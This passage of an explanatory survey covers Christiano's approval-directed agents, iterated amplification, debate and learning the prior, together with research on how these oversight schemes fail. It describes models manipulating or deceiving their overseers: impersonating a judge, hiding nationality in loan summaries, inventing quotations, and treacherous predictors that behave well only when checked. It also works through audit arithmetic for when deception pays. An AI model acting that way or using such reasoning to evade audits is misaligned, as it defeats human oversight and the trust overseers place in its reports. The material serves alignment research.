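The harder case is a system that developers find by testing many candidates and keeping whichever performs best. Christiano warned that agents selected for high approval in tests need not seek approval elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably pursue it. An agent with some other goal could score well for as long as doing so served that goal. In 2014 he considered such a search unlikely. After he changed his mind about gradient descent, he made it a priority either to handle this case or to identify the exact obstacles.

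### Manipulating the overseer

An agent that seeks high ratings might get them by changing the person who gives them. One reader asked what Arthur would do if it found an argument that would replace Hugh's values and make him approve of everything Arthur did. Christiano replied that this depends on how the agent compares its options. Suppose that Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and the manipulation at 0.1, but would rate them at 0 and 1 after being manipulated. An agent that maximises its next reward compares 0.9 for doing nothing with 1 for manipulating Hugh, so it manipulates him.

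Arthur instead forms a belief, p, about whether Hugh will have been manipulated, and uses the same belief for both options:

doing nothing: 0.9 × (1 − p)

manipulating: 0.1 × (1 − p) + p.

If Arthur thinks the probability p that it will manipulate Hugh is 1%, the expected rating is 0.891 for doing nothing and 0.109 for manipulating him, so Arthur does nothing. If p is 60%, the expected ratings are 0.36 and 0.64, so Arthur manipulates Hugh because it already expects to. Arthur switches to manipulation when p exceeds about 44%. Christiano acknowledged this risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy and relied more on other protections. Designers can make each action too small to include a whole takeover. They can also define approval as the rating Hugh would give if Arthur had not taken the action, so that manipulated ratings do not count.

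But Hugh still has to look at a description of the action, and Christiano later noted that the description might distort his judgment. Another critic argues that an agent looking for the highest rating is in effect looking for the evaluator's mistakes. This may be manageable with a short list of possible actions, but three paragraphs of English leave plenty of room for manipulation. Christiano responded that Hugh, with help, should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions.

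In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related training method at Google DeepMind and credited the 2014 proposal with a similar aim. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the later rewards it leads to. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later trick.

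In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, it received less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had withheld. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. In the data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA model did not, and scored about as well as possible without that information.

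The benefit disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its score as the forecast. The model in training again learned to secretly include nationality in the summary. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, which leaves the overseer open to deception. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later rewards but still has an incentive to manipulate the current approval.

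Some of their experiments also used a simple grid world in which approval came from a policy already known to be good. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces this policy with two trained classifiers, which estimate the probabilities that an action is intended and that it is a hack. The reward is the difference between the two probabilities. This is closer to practical use, but it again uses a learned predictor in place of the overseer.

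### The overseer's competence

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano thought this helped make them safe, but it also means that users must be roughly the intellectual equals of their AI systems. He thought they could be, because users can get help from other AIs and from people they trust, and can take days to assess a decision that an AI makes in seconds.

Some good decisions may still be impossible to explain in time. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would have great difficulty producing such a move, because the move depended on foresight that surprised humans. The score in Go shows that the move was good, but in a task without a reliable score, an overseer can't easily tell a brilliant plan from a harmful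 one. Rejecting both may be worth the lost performance.

### Byrnes's version without iterated amplification

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that iterated amplification would ever produce very powerful AI, but wants to keep the idea of approval-direction. His *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) builds on a comparison by Abram Demski in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An agent that maximises the output of its utility function may edit the function. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan with its current function, which usually gives a low score to the plan of editing it. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's approval may brainwash the person, and designers can prevent this by having the agent judge plans by the approval of the person as they are now.

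Byrnes argues that human pride already works like this. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and Hugh would be impressed. But as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes him less inclined to carry it out. Byrnes attributes this effect to an innate "Approval Reward" in the brain and suggests that an AI with brain-like learning might have something similar. Pride does not always prevent deception, but the example suggests that general intelligence is compatible with this sort of motivation.

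Demski had named two problems with approval-direction, and Byrnes does not claim to solve either. First, an AI might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it needs a learned model of the overseer, and that model may come to differ from the real person. Second, the modeled overseer may not understand the AI's ideas. If the AI is inventing new nanotechnology, a model of a present-day human will not produce useful evaluations of many of its plans.

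One commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Another worried that an AI might seek approval from copies of itself instead of from humans. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was studying pride as the Wright brothers studied birds, to learn principles that an engineer might use differently. He also noted that people can take pride in living up to a cartoon character's standards. Pride can therefore guide behaviour without an accurate model of any real person, but an AI's imagined overseer has to keep matching the real one.

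## Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for training an AI system on questions too hard for any one person to judge. A person answers a question with help from several copies of the current system, and developers train a new system to give the same answer alone. The new system then becomes the person's assistant, and the process repeats.

### A tree of short deliberations

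The ideal behind the method is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano described it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, an essay he wrote in 2016 and reposted in 2018. Suppose Hugh, the overseer, has an hour to answer a question and can ask a machine smaller questions. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had an hour and the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult more copies, without end.

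If F(M) stands for Hugh with access to a machine M, then HCH is a machine that satisfies

HCH = F(HCH).

Suppose everyone asks ten questions and the tree stops five levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 people, who together do more than 50 years of full-time work, though none of them thinks for longer than an hour.

HCH therefore keeps the aim of idealized reflection. Christiano called HCH his best precise account of a person's "enlightened judgment". But it does not require anyone to build a world, found a society or stay sane for thousands of years, as the 2012 definition required of the modelled person.

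A tree of short deliberations matches one long deliberation only if people can split hard questions into parts that each fit into an hour. Some insights may not split that way. People who see only a small part of a problem may also lose track of its purpose. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of someone who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants suggests increasing the number of views, and another does so by counting every view three times.

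One reader of Christiano's essay objected that many machines might satisfy the equation, including some weird ones. For example, if Hugh always passed his question to the machine unchanged and repeated its reply, any answer would satisfy the equation. Building the tree from the bottom avoids this problem, and iterated amplification does roughly that. Hugh first answers without a machine, then with a machine that imitates those answers, and so on.

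An earlier wording of *Humans Consulting HCH* explains why Christiano wanted a version that people could train. An AI could choose the action that HCH would score highest, and he thought this more likely to produce good actions. But nobody can find out what score HCH would give, so developers could never correct the AI's guesses. In the trainable version, a predictor forecasts what a person would say after consulting that same predictor. A real person can consult it and then answer, which shows whether the forecast was right.

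### The training procedure

Let X0 be the initial system, which may know nothing. Each round has four steps:

1. Hugh receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current system, Xn, answer the smaller questions.
3. Hugh combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new system, Xn+1, to give Hugh's final answer directly.

The first three steps are amplification, because Hugh and the copies together can do more than one copy alone. The fourth is distillation, which produces a faster system that is usually a little worse than the team it imitates. The *FAQ* compares the cycle to taking two steps forward and one step back.

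In the first round, the system's answers are useless, so Hugh answers what he can by himself. The system learns those simple answers. Hugh can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and the system learns those answers too. The way Hugh combines the parts determines what counts as a good answer, so nobody needs a separate measure.

Imitation is only part of the full proposal. According to the *FAQ*, most of the assurance that a new system is safe comes from rewarding it for actions the amplified overseer approves of, questioning it about its reasoning, and testing it on difficult cases. The goal is also more modest than HCH might suggest. The *FAQ* says the aim is to build capable assistants that try to help, and explicitly says they are not expected to make centuries' worth of philosophical progress.

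### One question through two levels

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Developers could train an AI to imitate human opinions, but these may be poor. They could instead train it on how real transport systems turned out, but each result takes about ten years.

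Hugh can split the question into which design is more useful, which costs less, and whether either has serious risks. He can then split the cost question into construction, maintenance, and how to weigh present costs against later ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the copies answering these smaller questions report that a tram would cost $900 million to build and $20 million a year to maintain, while a bus network would cost $300 million to build and $50 million a year to maintain. Over 30 years, the tram costs $1.5 billion and the buses $1.8 billion. If future costs are discounted at 5% a year, the totals fall to about $1.21 billion and $1.07 billion, so the buses are about $139 million cheaper. If the tram can carry 20% more people at rush hour and neither design has unusual risks, Hugh has to decide whether the extra capacity is worth $139 million.

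The choice of 5% and the value of extra capacity are partly moral judgments. Christiano and colleagues hope the system will learn such judgments from how people combine answers, while also learning to forecast costs.

During training, nobody has to work through the whole tree at once. In an early round, someone answers the question about cost using a system that can already estimate construction and maintenance, and the next system learns to answer it in one step. In a later round, Hugh asks which design costs less and receives only the conclusion. This saves a lot of work, but he no longer sees the figures unless he asks for them.

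### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, using a hand-written program in place of the person to split each question into parts. The table shows how the program split the questions and how many times the researchers consulted it.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle of 64 items many times | Apply it half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
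| Find the value of a variable defined by others | Find the values of those others | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a connected group | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest path in a network | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all values that match a pattern | Fill one gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

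For example, to find where the shuffle sends an item after four steps, the program splits the question into two: where the item is after two steps, and where an item in that position would be after another two. The system learns to answer two-step questions first. Its answers can then help with four-step questions, then eight-step ones, and eventually questions with as many as 63 steps.

The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised training, which needed tens of millions of examples, each with its correct answer. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with thousands or tens of thousands of queries to the program, without being given the correct answers to the full questions. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues did not expect it to be faster, since its purpose is to work where nobody has the correct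 answers.

The experiments showed that training can remain stable while the system learns from a team that includes itself. A program split up every task, and each task had an obvious way to be split, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real problems. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more queries.

Errors also accumulated between levels. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than its assistants were on the easier ones, because it needed several of their answers to be correct. If Hugh needs three answers and each is independently correct 95% of the time, all three will be correct only 86% of the time.

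The researchers trained a second model to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers, and they used this model instead of the program to produce the system's training answers. In a version with real people, the final system would therefore imitate a team in which a model predicting the human's behavior took the human's place.

### Decomposition and debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried decomposition on realistic work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites a 2021 project that summarised books in stages, with human feedback, as an early success. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as an open question which tasks people can usefully split, and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they do.

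Most of the recent experiments test debate, a related method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The debaters, each trying to win, answer the smaller questions that independent copies would answer in amplification.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

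In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More importantly for tasks without known answers, accuracy stayed near its peak, so developers would not have to guess when to stop training.

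The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and errors. Giving the solver a chance to reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to deceive the judge unless developers restrict the players.

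In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no significant effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so these results support independent criticism more than they support the deep recursion in HCH.

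Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, after arranging for about half to start with a false general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning one AI adviser, which might be defending either statement, did not help. When the researchers combined several people's votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

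These are real gains, but a judge who is right 58% or 65% of the time is far from a reliable teacher. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised system. Every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger. Amplification is meant to keep the difference in ability small by giving the overseer more help in every round.

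### Where capture can re-enter

Distillation replaces Hugh and his assistants with a predictor, which makes predictor capture possible again. The new system could reproduce every recorded answer and still contain agents waiting for an important question.

Better prediction might not solve this. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reads Christiano's argument about the universal prior as suggesting that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive agents. A reader of the overview suggested that this would be a failure of training, since the developers wanted a predictor and got something else. Hubinger replied that the best possible score on a prediction task should require something like ideal inference from the universal prior. If that inference is malign, the objective is unsafe even when training succeeds.

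"Perfect" can have two meanings here. A system can match Hugh on every possible question, which makes it faithful to him by definition. Hubinger says imitation leads to HCH only in this limit, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A system can also reason perfectly from a finite record, which is all that real developers will have, but it then inherits any flaw in its prior. Hubinger adds that practical approximations to ideal inference might still be completely safe.

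The risk arises in every round, because each new system learns from a team that includes the previous one. Suppose a captured system in the transport example reports that the buses will cost $50 million a year to maintain, when the true figure is $70 million. The true 30-year total for the buses is about $1.38 billion, and the tram is cheaper by about $169 million. Hugh combines the reported figures correctly but reaches the wrong conclusion, and the developers then train the next system to repeat it.

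Hubinger points out that if training used approval ratings instead of imitation, the ideal result would be a tree of both people and models, rather than people alone. The models would try to win the approval of the people they advise, and they might offer ideas that no human would have had. But training would directly reward a model for fooling Hugh.

### What human answers can correct

Unlike the 2012 human model, the system makes predictions that Hugh can check. He can answer a question again without the system's help, or split the question differently and compare the results. In the transport example, he could ask what similar bus networks cost to run. Developers can then train the system on his corrected answers.

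Random checks work well against a system that makes mistakes at a steady rate. If 1% of its answers are bad and Hugh carefully checks 1,000 of them, the chance that he finds no bad answer is about 1 in 23,000. If only one answer in a million is bad, the chance that he finds none is 99.9%. A system that answers badly only when nobody is checking will pass every check, however many he makes.

More human data would not expose such a system, because the data only measure how well it imitates Hugh during training, not what it will do when a false answer can give it lasting power.

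To deal with this, the *FAQ* proposes unpredictable audits. Most of the time, the amplified overseer gives the new system's answers a quick look. Occasionally it investigates one in great detail, including the reasoning behind it, and penalises any deception severely. Suppose that a successful deception is worth 10 points, the penalty is 1,000, and the overseer audits 1% of answers. If audits always detect deception, its expected value is

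0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1.

The system does slightly better by being honest. But if audits detect only half of all deceptions, the expected value of deception rises to 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, which makes it the better choice. A system with a long-term aim may also ignore the points and wait for a decision that nobody can audit or reverse.

The *FAQ* argues that the overseer should win this contest because it consists of a person and many trusted copies of the previous system, and the new system is weaker than that team. Hubinger is less confident, because the new system may find a more efficient way to do what the team does and end up stronger than it. Even a stronger overseer could lose if deception is easier to hide than to find. Once a system becomes deceptive, it may also start to disguise its internal workings, so an inspection between rounds could come too late.

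In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky questions whether the parts of the method fit together. His general complaint is that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but the answers seemed to make other difficulties worse, and no single concrete version of the scheme appeared to meet all the requirements at once.

### Reliability and security amplification

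Christiano divided part of the problem into two smaller ones. One of them, reliability amplification, aims to turn a system that is usually right into one that is almost always right. If each copy independently gives the correct answer 80% of the time, a majority vote of three copies is correct about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is correct about 99% of the time.

However, copies of one system are not independent, and if the system is captured, every copy could make the same false statement. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence about ordinary errors. They gave AI judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss a debate in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models,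 the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Mixing models helped, but distillation normally gives Hugh many copies of the same assistant.

Security amplification, which Christiano proposed in 2016, concerns rare inputs that make a system behave badly. He measured security by how hard it is to find such an input, and wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty. After 20 rounds, an attacker who initially needed 1,000 attempts would need about a billion if each round doubled the number, but only 21,000 if each round added 1,000.

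His main idea was meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". One copy could read each word and answer questions about it, while other copies worked out the sentence's meaning from those answers. An attacker would have to make one of the copies produce the phrase on its own. Similarly, a copy might judge whether one step of a dangerously persuasive argument follows from the previous step, without reading the full argument.

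One critic replied that copies following simple rules can together carry out any computation. A harmful process could therefore run across the group even if every copy handled its part sensibly. Christiano later decided that meta-execution could not work by itself, though he still thought the general approach was plausible.

Christiano noted that security amplification removes only weaknesses that came from the human, such as vulnerability to trickery. A captured predictor is a weakness that the learning process introduces, so it would remain even if security amplification succeeded completely.

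### Universality

In his work on universality, Christiano tries to define what an overseer must understand to supervise another system. An overseer is universal for a system if it knows everything the system could reasonably be said to believe. Suppose an AI recommends a bridge design without mentioning that it has worked out a 5% chance of the bridge collapsing. A universal overseer would know about that risk.

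No fixed overseer could be universal for every system, because someone could always build a more complicated system. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's resources grow with the system it supervises. One candidate for such an overseer is HCH, or an amplified team that approximates it.

His partial definition compares beliefs from the viewpoint of an outside observer. Let A(Q) be the overseer's estimate of some quantity Q, and let Φ be any suitable information about what the overseer and the system believe. The overseer "dominates" the system if, for every Q and Φ,

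E[Q | Φ] = E[A(Q) | Φ],

where E is the observer's expectation. In the bridge example, suppose the overseer estimates a 1% risk of collapse. If the observer learns both estimates and moves towards 5%, the observer thinks that the system knows something the overseer has missed. If the observer stays at 1%, this comparison gives no reason to think so.

If an overseer met the definition, an observer who learned a great deal about both the overseer and the system would still have no reason to expect the system to outwit the overseer, though the overseer could still be wrong. This would help guard against capture, because a hypothesis that plans to deceive people must have beliefs about when deception will succeed. But Christiano did not define which beliefs can "reasonably" be ascribed to a system, and without that definition nobody can test an overseer for universality.

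### Adversarial training and the smallest circuit

In adversarial training, a team searches for inputs that make a system misbehave, and developers train the system not to misbehave on them. The team might imitate a situation in which nobody is checking. But the system could behave well until it receives a signal that the team cannot fake, such as the solution to a mathematical puzzle that is easy to check but too hard for the team to solve.

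Relaxed adversarial training does not require anyone to produce an input that triggers a catastrophe. Instead, the amplified overseer examines the system's internal workings and estimates the probability that the system would ever cause one. Throughout training, developers adjust the system to lower that estimate. Hubinger thinks this might prevent deception from developing, whereas occasional inspections have to detect it afterwards. The overseer could look for something simpler than deception, such as whether the system chooses its answers based on what will happen later. However, training might produce a system whose internal workings only look safe to the overseer.

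Christiano has also asked whether a different predictor, the smallest circuit that can do the task, could exclude hostile agents from the start. A circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations, and its size is the number of operations. Every step of computation needs its own parts, so the smallest circuit is unlikely to simulate whole civilisations. It might still contain a hostile optimizer, a part that searches for ways to achieve its own aims.

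An informal argument suggests that the smallest circuit that does a task would not contain a hostile optimizer. A hostile optimizer has to work out that it should cooperate for now, and then do the task. If the task takes a million operations and this reasoning takes another 20,000, a circuit that just does the task is smaller.

The argument assumes that the reasoning about aims can be separated from the part that performs the task. The optimizer might find shortcuts that bring the total down to 920,000 operations, and there might be no circuit that small without an optimizer. Hubinger's earlier objection to speed limits also applies, since the smallest circuit may work by searching for another algorithm. Even if the smallest circuit is always safe, developers have no practical way to find it. Gradient descent adjusts a network whose size they have already chosen, and usually stops at one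 of many solutions that work.

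## Replacing the prior with human judgment

Audits and adversarial training try to catch a hostile agent after a system has started to learn. In 2020, Christiano proposed removing the advantage that lets such an agent win. He thought developers make a mistake when they build a system on a prior that doesn't match their own beliefs, and he looked for a way to use people's judgments as the prior instead. One of his two reasons was his 2016 argument that agents inside the universal prior could capture a system that relies on it.

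### How an agent can win with a better prior

A belief appears directly in a universal prior if some program simply makes the predictions that follow from it. It appears indirectly if a program contains something that works the belief out, such as an agent that thinks about what sort of world it probably lives in. Xu's imaginary version of Python, where the shortest programs begin by switching to ordinary Python, is an indirect case without an agent.

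Most people have a direct picture of the world, in which the universe is lawful and fairly simple, not a hypothesis in the mind of someone trying to solve a prediction problem. Christiano still expected indirect programs to dominate, because drawing a program at random is a poor way to form expectations. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its particular world could do better just by thinking, for example by making the anthropic update and setting aside programs in which its choices make no difference.

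Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct hypothesis needs 1,000 bits to produce some data. An agent with better expectations needs only 500 bits to pick out the same data, and describing the agent takes 300. The indirect program is then 800 bits long and has 2^200 times the weight of the direct one. If describing the agent took 600 bits, the indirect program would be 1,100 bits long and the direct hypothesis would have more weight.

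Christiano had two concerns about a system that an agent has taken over in this way. The first was that it might generalize badly, because the agent might care about good predictions only in some simple sense that does not extend to the questions people most need answered. People would then be at a disadvantage against AI systems whose goals depend only on easier questions. The second was the treacherous behavior from his 2016 argument, in which an agent predicts well only as long as that serves its own goals.

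He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance they would cause real harm. He had considered many ways to accept a bad prior and limit the damage, and had come to think that making them work would be difficult. If a system can learn a better prior than the one it started with, it will tend to adopt that prior, and so will whatever agent is using it.

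Finding the right prior therefore became "plan A". Suppose the developers in the example above had started with the prior that needs only 500 bits. The agent's program would still need 800, because it also has to describe the agent, so the direct hypothesis would lead by 300 bits. A neural network can only approximate an ideal prior. Christiano wanted networks to be unable to learn a prior that predictably beats their original one.

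This reasoning assumes the agent has no other advantage. One reader suggested that the direct hypothesis might still lose to agents that save bits on locating humanity, so the right prior would have to include the anthropic update too. Christiano agreed that the simulation argument complicates the matter but did not try to settle it.

### Information that nobody can check

Christiano's other reason concerned neural networks and did not involve other universes. He called information "inaccessible" if people cannot check it and a model does not learn to report it by learning to report things they can check. A model that predicts what Alice will say may represent her thoughts in detail, but people can check only its predictions of her words. Similarly, it is easier to check what a bank statement says than who really controls the account.

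Developers could reward the model for plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts. The model might then learn to report what it represents, or to give whatever answer its trainers will like best. The second policy could be simpler, because a capable model already has a lot of information about its trainers but would need new machinery to translate its representation of Alice into words.

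Beth Barnes, who worked on the problem with Christiano at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that mistakes in the training data also favour an agent that thinks about its trainers. Suppose someone labels a photograph of a malamute as a husky. An honest model of dogs will probably answer "malamute" and be marked wrong, while an agent that predicts what people will write may answer "husky" and be marked right. If the honest model gives the mistaken label a probability of 10% and the agent gives it 50%, the odds shift in the agent's favour by a factor of five, or about 2.3 bits. If the two do equally well on all other photographs, 100 such mistakes would offset about 230 extra bits in the agent's description.

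If people refused to rely on inaccessible information, they could ask their AI systems only about measurable results, and they would do badly against an AI that used everything it knew. Christiano imagined a company with a similar problem, which makes every decision by testing its effect on something easy to measure. The company would let its code become unmaintainable, use up its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators. People need access to the particular facts that determine whether life is going well, whereas an AI could become dangerous if it could pursue any long-term goal.

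### Learning the prior

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) describes an algorithm for getting the predictions that people would make if they could study all of a system's training data. It uses these symbols:

- D is a set of labelled examples. Each is a pair (x, y), where x is a case, such as a photograph, and y is its label.
- D* is a set of new cases without labels, which may differ from D in some systematic way.
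- z is a body of background statements that a person can take as given while labelling.
- Prior(z) is the probability that a person gives to z before seeing D.
- P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person gives to label y for case x, assuming that z is true.

If D were small, someone could study it and then label new cases. If D* were too large for one person, people could label a random sample of it and a model could learn to label the rest. But D may contain billions of examples. The algorithm therefore searches for a z that captures what a person would have learned from them. The best one, z*, is the z with the highest value of

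log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over every pair (x, y) in D.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. A good z has to be plausible to people in advance and help them predict the labels in D. Nobody needs to think about more than one example at a time.

For forecasting, z might contain methods for extending trends and estimates of important quantities. Christiano also wanted z to express uncertainty, for example with an estimate that each person with a disease infects between two and three others. He described z as a full set of beliefs, not one definite hypothesis. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review from 2022, doubts that the concrete versions of the scheme could produce anything except a single best z.

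People cannot judge every possible z against every example, so the full procedure uses models that imitate their judgments:

1. People judge some candidates for z and use them to label examples from D. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgment.
2. A computer searches for the z with the highest score. People keep judging new candidates during the search, and developers keep retraining the models.
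3. People use z* to label a random sample of D*.
4. Developers train a fast model on those labels and use it for the rest of D*.

Humans generalize from D to D*, the step where the choice of prior matters most. The fast model only has to extend their answers from a random sample to other cases of the same kind. One reader asked whether this model would bring back the strange prior of neural networks. Christiano replied that networks work well in this situation because developers can draw as many samples as they like from the cases the model will face.

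### Dogs on snow and dogs on grass

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but cannot recognise the breeds, and no guide to breeds exists. Every husky in the training set D is on snow, but some huskies in D*, the set to be classified, are on grass. An ordinary network might learn to label a picture "husky" when its bottom half has white pixels, since this rule fits D as well as any description of the dog.

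Here z is a written guide to the breeds. The table compares three guides, using invented numbers and base-2 logarithms. It assumes that no other breed in D appears on snow. With either of the first two guides, people assign the correct label 95% probability on each photograph. The third guide tells them to copy the labels of a large neural network, which raises that probability to 99%.

| Guide | Log prior | Score with 100 photographs | Score with 1,000 photographs |
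|---|---|---|---|
| A husky looks like a large, fluffy wolf | −10 | −17.4 | −84.0 |
| A husky is a dog on snow | −20 | −27.4 | −94.0 |
| Copy this network's labels | −20 | −21.4 | −34.5 |

The first two guides fit the data equally well, so the difference between them comes entirely from the prior. People who know about animals expect breed to depend on the dog, not the ground, so they consider the first guide about 1,000 times more likely. With 100 photographs, that guide has the best score. People then use it to label a sample of D*, and recognise a husky on grass.

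With 1,000 photographs, copying the network wins easily, because its small advantage on each photograph adds up while the penalty from the human prior stays the same. This defeats the purpose of the scheme, because nobody knows what the network will do with a husky on grass. On AXRP, Barnes says a guide that explains some of the network's knowledge to people ought to beat one that tells them to trust the network blindly. In the example, a more detailed description of huskies that also got people to 99% would win if they found it more plausible than "copy this network". The scheme must therefore be able to express everything useful the network has learned in a form people can understand.

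### When z is too long to read

A z that yields predictions as good as a modern network's may be far too long for one person to read. Christiano imagines z as a library of facts and rules of thumb. Two models could debate what to predict for a given x, assuming that everything in the library is true, and show the person only the few passages that matter. Amplification could also help the person use a long z. Without one of these methods, z could contain only what a person has time to read.

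Amplification and debate also need z. On AXRP, Barnes describes two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by thinking about energy or about forces. Each has learned from many past problems that one approach works better, but neither can give any further argument for it. To settle the question, they would have to go through all the past problems, and do so again whenever a similar disagreement came up. The search for z goes through the data once and records the lesson.

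Lukas Finnveden asked whether this made amplification safer or only more capable. Barnes replied that the two are hard to separate. Without z, developers must refuse to answer questions that depend on a huge dataset, use an enormous amount of computing on each one, or trust answers that nobody has checked.

Christiano first suggested that z could be trillions of words long if another model stored it and produced a word or a short summary on request. He later moved away from this idea. The weights of an ordinary network are already a compressed record of D, so he came to expect that z would be about as large as those weights and would have to look a lot like them.

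Barnes describes one such version, in which z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. If a blind person had to label the photographs, a guide written only in words would have to explain how to calculate edges and shapes from individual pixels. With an annotated network, the person could run the parts that detect pointed ears and fluffy coats and then reason about the results. Someone who saw a snow detector feeding straight into the "husky" output would give that z a low prior. If a note called a boat detector a floppy-ear detector, people who relied on the note would label dogs badly, and the likelihood would fall.

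The scheme therefore depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It also resembles "microscope AI", Chris Olah's proposal that people study what a network has learned and use that knowledge themselves without deploying the network.

Judging a large z as a whole is harder than using it. A person can label one photograph using only the relevant pages, but Prior(z) depends on every page. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that even a very good z may have a tiny probability. If z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. Real statements are related in complicated ways, so nobody can simply multiply their probabilities.

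In 2022, Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger discussed whether people could judge small groups of statements and combine the results. The review uses a four-sided die to show why this can fail. Consider two sets of claims about a roll:

- Set A: it is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4.
- Set B: it is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3.

In both sets, each claim has a probability of 1/2 and each pair of claims has a probability of 1/4. But all the claims in set A are true whenever the die shows 1, while the claims in set B can never all be true together. Someone who sees only two claims at a time cannot tell the sets apart, and similar examples exist for groups of any size. A dishonest debater could use this to defend a contradictory z. Irving and Shah thought researchers would need to understand when such failures occur to block these arguments or ensure a short rebuttal always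 exists.

### Whether the search could return a manipulative z

The scheme uses neural networks to search for a better prior, and those networks have the prior that Christiano wanted to replace. A reader of *Learning the prior* asked how anyone could start from a malign prior and end with one known to be safe. An agent inside the search could offer a z that gives sensible results until an important moment. The reader thought this could be prevented only if the agent were too weak to do it or people had tools good enough to verify z. In the second case, the agent would try to make z look safe to the tools.

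Another reader feared that z might carry messages no human could understand. Christiano replied that z will stay readable because its only use is to help people make predictions. The fast model also gains nothing by learning extra facts about D, since its training rewards it for matching people's answers rather than for being right.

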